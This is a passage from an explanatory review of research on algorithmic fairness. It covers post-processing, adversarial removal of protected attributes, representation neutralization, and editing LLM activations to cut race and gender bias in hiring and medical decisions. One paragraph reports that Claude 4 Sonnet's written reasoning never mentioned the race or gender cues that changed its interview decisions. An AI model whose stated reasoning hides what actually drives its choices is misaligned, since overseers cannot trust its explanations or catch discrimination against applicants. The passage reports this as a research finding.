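Calibrated equalized odds overcorrected the ordinary network's bias: women with high earnings went from being 9.4 points less likely than men with high earnings to get a correct prediction to being 14.8 points more likely. Du and colleagues cite Hardt and colleagues for this method, but according to AIF360 it comes from Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Unlike the earlier method, it also keeps scores calibrated, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 merit the outcome. Pleiss and colleagues proved that calibration is compatible with equalizing only one kind of error, so the method cannot generally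 deliver equalized odds. By default, AIF360 equalizes a weighted mix of false positives and false negatives, which can leave a large gap in true positive rates.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives broader support for this part of the survey. In its tests on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, existing remedies moved unfairness from one measure to another without improving all of them, but more accurate models had less unfairness in total.

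### What fairness costs in accuracy

Du and colleagues warn that reducing bias may lower accuracy, especially for groups outside the protected one. Their own results only partly support this, since optimized pre-processing raised both accuracy and parity on COMPAS. The accuracy gain could be partly luck, because if they tested on a fifth of the records, the sampling error on an accuracy near 70% would be about 1.3 points. The error would be smaller when comparing two models on the same people.

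Begley and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it compares methods at the same level of fairness. All their models were small neural networks. The table shows the best test accuracy, in per cent, each method reached while keeping the difference in approval rates within a limit. Adversarial training penalises a network when a second network can predict the protected attribute from the first network's output.

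| Method | Adult, limit 0.10 | Adult, limit 0.01 | COMPAS, limit 0.10 | COMPAS, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player game | 84.71 | 83.29 | 74.05 | 73.11 |
| Adversarial training | 84.65 | 83.15 | 75.19 | 74.15 |
| Post-processing | 84.69 | 83.30 | 74.81 | 73.20 |

Tightening the limit lowered performance by about 1.4 or 1.5 points on Adult and 0.9 to 1.6 on COMPAS. The methods differ so little on Adult that a developer could reasonably choose by other criteria, such as whether the system will have data on people's groups. These figures make every method look better than it is, because Begley and co-authors picked the best result on the test data.

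The methods differed more under equalized odds. At a limit of 0.02 on Adult, the two-player game reached 84.18% accuracy and a post-processing method only 82.77%. At a limit of 0.01, adversarial training dropped to 75.43% because the network gave everyone the same prediction, which satisfies equalized odds perfectly but is useless.

The loss in accuracy can be larger when the starting model is stronger. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers networks that learn from many tables and can then make predictions on a new one. Across 12 tasks, including Adult and COMPAS, a fair version scored 39–50% lower than a leading ordinary model on three measures of unfairness, but its accuracy was 5.2% lower.

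Average accuracy also doesn't show which group loses out. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that on tables of data, remedies often help the disadvantaged group while making results significantly worse for the advantaged one. This supports the survey's warning, but whether the loss is unjust depends on how the advantaged group got its lead. If past loan officers favoured its members, losing some approvals may simply correct that favouritism.

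### Which method to choose, and how far to trust the tests

No remedy has emerged as the best. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) reports that none dominated on Adult, COMPAS and a set of bank marketing records. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) finds no widely accepted way to train neural networks under fairness constraints.

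*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared all three stages on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Post-processing tended to give the steadiest balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighting reliably improved fairness but lowered accuracy, while in-processing preserved accuracy but narrowed the fairness gaps less. This gives some reason to doubt that the prejudice remover's success on Adult would carry over to other in-processing methods. The study focused mainly on artificial records with noise added to protect privacy, though, so the ranking may differ on ordinary data.

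Much of this evidence comes from the same few datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in the research it reviewed. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) cites work by Fabris and colleagues showing that neither is appropriate for comparing remedies. Adult comes from the 1994 census, and its income cutoff of $50,000 is arbitrary. COMPAS records whether the police arrested someone again, which depends on where they patrol and who commits crimes.

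Researchers also clean the COMPAS data differently. Du and colleagues used 6,167 records, Begley and colleagues 5,278, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi 5,050, so accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable. Kliachkin and colleagues built their tests on newer census data instead, which addresses the age of the Adult dataset but not the doubtful labels in COMPAS.

How fair a method appears also depends on the make-up of the test data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight established methods for reducing bias with eight that put a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt. The established methods were fairer and on average 11.1% more accurate. Earlier studies had favoured language models partly because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and for each label. When Li and colleagues used such test sets, the language models'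 fairness scores improved by 36.2–138.4%, but real applicant pools are not balanced this way.

### Raising accuracy for groups with too few examples

Prediction quality disparity needs other remedies, the most direct of which is collecting more varied data. Du and colleagues cite *Faces of the World*, a dataset designed to have equal numbers of faces from two genders and four ethnic groups.

For medicine and other fields where data is expensive, Du and co-authors suggest generating artificial examples with a pair of networks. One produces pictures, and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. They report that models trained on generated faces of all ages do as well for people over 60 as for younger people, but give no figures. The generator learns from existing pictures, so if these include few older people, its output may lack the variety needed to train the model. Angelozzi and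 Arcolezi warn that artificial data can reproduce or even amplify existing bias.

Transfer learning uses a better dataset from a related task. In the survey's example, researchers first trained a network on *Faces of the World* and then trained it further to detect facial attributes, which raised accuracy overall and for the separate race and gender groups. Such a method can work without making anyone worse off, unlike equalizing approval rates when the number of loans is fixed.

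Ordinary improvements in training can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing bias on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training was competitive with methods designed for fairness. Randomly altering the training pictures, a common technique for improving accuracy, made models fairer and more accurate on several datasets. Developers therefore have reason to try these steps before concluding that fairness requires a loss of accuracy.

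The survey's last suggestion is multi-task learning, which trains one network to predict gender, race and age from a face at the same time. Du and colleagues report significant gains in accuracy for different groups. But this trains the network to encode race and gender, which their remedies for discrimination via representation are meant to prevent.

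## Can a protected attribute be removed from what a network has learned?

The multi-task network described above encodes race and gender on purpose, but networks often encode them unintentionally. To prevent this, Du and colleagues first suggest balancing the training data. For text, crowd workers can produce a copy of the dataset with the genders swapped, and developers then train the network on both versions. Du and colleagues warn that a network can still encode gender or race after balancing.

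Du and co-authors cite an experiment from Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Half the tweets were in African American English and half in Standard American English, with the same mix of positive and negative tweets in each half. Dialect stood in for the author's race. They then trained a new classifier to predict race from the finished network's representation *h(x)*. It was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they skewed the data to link race with sentiment, the figure rose to 73.5%, so balancing the data reduced the leak but left much of it in place.

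A leak doesn't prove discrimination, because the network's last layers may ignore the information. But the size of the leak limits how unequal the outcomes can be. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a model approves a share *p*₀ of group 0 and a larger share *p*₁ of group 1. Someone who guessed that all the approved people were in group 1 and all the others in group 0 would be right with probability

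½*p*₁ + ½(1 − *p*₀) = ½ + ½(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The best possible classifier must do at least as well as this. If it is right 64.5% of the time, the approval rates can differ by at most 29 percentage points, and if it is right only 50% of the time, they can't differ at all.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to bring that accuracy down to 50%. The version in Begley and colleagues' comparison worked on the network's output, whereas the survey's version works on the representation. Du and colleagues write the network as *f(x)* = *c*(*h(x)*), where *h* produces the representation and *c* turns it into a prediction. A second network, the adversary *g*, tries to predict the protected attribute *z* from *h(x)*. The two sides have different objectives, where L measures the error of a prediction:

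*g* minimises L(*g*(*h(x)*), *z*)

*h* and *c* minimise L(*c*(*h(x)*), *y*) − λ L(*g*(*h(x)*), *z*)

Because of the minus sign, the main network does better when the adversary does worse. Training alternates between the two, repeatedly updating *h* to make *z* harder to predict and *g* to predict it better.

The weight λ sets how heavily training weighs hiding the attribute against task performance. Suppose one representation gives a task error of 0.30 and an adversary error of 0.40. Another gives a task error of 0.38 and an adversary error of 0.69, which is the log loss of pure guessing. Training minimises the task error minus λ times the adversary error. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.26 and 0.31, so training favours the first representation. With λ at 1, they are −0.10 and −0.31, so it favours the second, which hides *z*.

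Du and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy and make training unstable. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if different shares of the groups merit the outcome. A lender relying on a representation with no trace of *z* would approve both groups at the same rate, so it could not match the perfect lender of the first section, whose approval rates differed.

In the 2019 version, Du and colleagues also wrote that adversarial training could ensure equality of opportunity. But hiding *z* guarantees only demographic parity. The even split of loans in the first section met demographic parity but failed equality of opportunity.

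### What a fresh classifier still recovers

The 2019 version also warns that an adversary's failure to predict *z* isn't enough to show that the network no longer encodes it. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, for example, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during adversarial training and stayed there, as if the attribute had been removed. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representation. The table shows this classifier's accuracy, in per cent, and how accuracy on the main task changed. "Mention" is the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

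| Task, attribute | Recovered after ordinary training | Recovered after adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The method roughly halved the leak of race in the sentiment task but barely changed the leak of gender. The 56.0% in the first row was measured on tweets the researchers had used to monitor the training. On 166,000 new tweets, the fresh classifier reached 59.7%. By the formula above, approval rates could still differ by 19 points, or by more if a better classifier exists.

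The fresh classifier probably does better because it trains on a fixed representation, while the adversary has to keep up with one that changes to defeat it, and may never catch up. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words appeared more often in the tweets whose race label the fresh classifiers consistently got right. They suggest that training updates the representations of these words too seldom to remove their association with one group.

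Strengthening the adversary did not reliably solve the problem. Raising λ to 5 reduced accuracy on the sentiment task to 50%, which is chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task.

Du and colleagues recommended concept vectors as an independent check. Concept vectors come from a linear classifier, while Elazar and Goldberg used a classifier with a hidden layer, which could find more complicated patterns. Failing to find a concept vector is therefore weaker evidence that the attribute was removed than failing to recover the attribute with a newly trained neural network.

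The survey also covers two alternatives to an adversary. One keeps the cleaned representation in the same form as the input. For example, it splits a photograph of a face into a picture without the protected attribute and a remainder that contains it. People can see what the method changed by looking at the picture, which they couldn't do with a list of internal numbers.

The other alternative penalises the distance between the two groups' representations. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance that one group's points would have to move to match the other's. If the representation were a single number, with values 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, the distance would be 1. Maximum mean discrepancy, another measure, compares the groups' averages on many functions of the representation. Neither measure requires training two networks against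 each other, but reducing the distance to zero would again force equal approval rates.

### Leaving the representation biased

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues took a different approach in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021). They argue that nobody can guarantee the removal of all sensitive information from a representation, and that trying to remove it may also remove information the task needs. They leave the representation as it is and retrain only the layers that use it.

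The researchers first train an ordinary network and freeze the part that produces *h(x)*. They then pair people who have the same label but different protected attributes, and average their representations. For example, two people who both merit a loan might have the representations (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the second number tracks gender. Their average is (3, 0). From this average, the last layers learn to predict the mean of the original network's outputs for the two people, so they can't use gender.

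Training these layers only on averages would not prepare them for a real applicant, whose second number isn't 0. The training therefore adds a term that penalises changes in the output as the representation moves from the average towards one of the two people.

The method doesn't require data on anyone's group, either. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues train another network to exaggerate the bias and use its confidence to guess who belongs to which group. Among people with the favourable label, they assign those with the most confident predictions to the advantaged group.

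They tested the method on MEPS, a US survey of households' medical care and spending, by predicting who would use medical care heavily. The parity ratio between non-white and white patients rose from 0.866 to 0.964, while accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.839. The ordinary network already passed the usual 0.8 test, so the change in equalized odds is more informative. That measure, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, roughly halved from −0.210 to −0.099. Another table in the paper gives the parity ratio as 0.936 for a model with the same accuracy and odds gap, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

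Du, Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether the last layers relied less on gender in the Adult income data. They compared the direction in the representation that best predicted "male" with the direction that best predicted a high-income decision. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.272 to 0.075. This comparison is closer to the survey's central idea than a test for leaks, because it concerns what the decision uses, not just what the network encodes. They describe the result as alleviating discrimination rather than eliminating it.

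### Editing a language model as it runs

Retraining even part of a network may be impractical for a large language model. Du and colleagues noted that BERT and XLNet, two language models of the time, needed days of training on billions of words, which made it hard to clean their data or add a fairness penalty. Today's models are far larger. Developers adapt each such model to many tasks, and any bias in it can spread to all of those tasks.

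One remedy in the survey is to find the neurons that encode a protected attribute and set them to zero, which requires no retraining. Du and colleagues report no experiment with it. They also say that networks usually encode gender and race in combinations of neurons rather than single ones, which is a reason to doubt the remedy.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a similar idea, editing directions instead of neurons. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked language models to decide which candidates to interview. The models included the commercial systems GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

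Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared despite the same instructions, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed language about diversity from the company description, so that language was not the cause.

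Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and neither appeared in its written reasoning. Asking for reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap came back when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

For the open models, they could edit the activations, the internal numbers that make up the representation. They found a direction *u* for race and another for gender by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, using a separate set of artificial examples. They then scaled each direction to length 1. Concept vectors serve the same purpose but come from a classifier's boundary. For each direction, the edit replaces an activation *v* with

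*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the direction is (1, 0), and the groups' average positions are 4 and 0. The midpoint is 2, so the edit gives (2, 1). Setting the position to zero instead would give (0, 1).

Both edits put everyone at the same position along *u*, so the model can no longer use that position to tell the groups apart. But zeroing may put everyone outside the model's normal range. If the group averages were 104 and 100, the midpoint would be 102, while zero would be far from both averages. Zeroing worked on some models in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that these models' unusually large activations may be the reason.

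The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the directions came from examples with explicit signals such as names. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly for three models (by 0.10 to 1.11 points) but by 3.71 points for the smaller Gemma-3.

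This is much stronger evidence for changing a finished network than the survey had. But Karvonen and Marks judged success by interview rates, so a newly trained classifier might still recover race from the edited activations. Their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which real screening would include. And an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't edit its activations.

### How well such edits carry over

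New prompts were less successful in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025). The study used two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to judge invented applicants for university places and jobs. In the admissions test, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white names and just under 50% of those with Black names. Telling it that discrimination was illegal and unethical made the bias worse.

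Researchers searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together encode race. They wanted directions where swapping two applicants' values changed the decision just as swapping their names would. For Gemma, they chose 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the swaps then matched the effect of changing names in about 85% of cases. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races cut Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

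Deleting the subspace worked even better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect, so the cause is probably general damage to the representation rather than the loss of information about race. Nguyen and Tan tracked the acceptance rate as well as the bias, so a model that rejected everyone would not be counted as a success.

The subspace from admissions also worked for hiring. But when the researchers put the same facts in a bulleted list, averaging reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When they stated each applicant's race outright, averaging the subspace reduced the bias about as much as averaging the whole representation did. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a single direction for race, and they edited every layer instead of one. Any of these differences could explain why their edit carried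 over better, but neither study tested them separately.

The two studies also found bias in opposite directions, and newer audits suggest that the direction varies between models and prompts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between models from 2023 and 2024. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scoring in favour of women as widespread, but says the direction may depend on how the task and job description are worded. This supports using midpoint edits rather than a fixed bonus for one group, because they don't require knowing which group the model favours.

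Some researchers now look for protected attributes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret. Mengnan Du's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, lists several papers on sparse autoencoders, but none concerns demographic bias. One from 2026 uses sparse autoencoders to remove noise from concept vectors and reports that this makes steering a model 4–16% more successful.

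Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied the technique to race. In two Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to "African American" in hospital notes and also to words about cocaine and prison. When they strengthened it, the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The models' explanations never mentioned race. Such strong artificial changes show that the feature can affect decisions, but not how much it does so in normal use.

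Ahsan and Wallace then set the feature to zero, much as the survey proposed for neurons. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, this reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. The method worked less well on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports better results for images, with large gains in fairness on two sets of face photographs and no loss of task performance.
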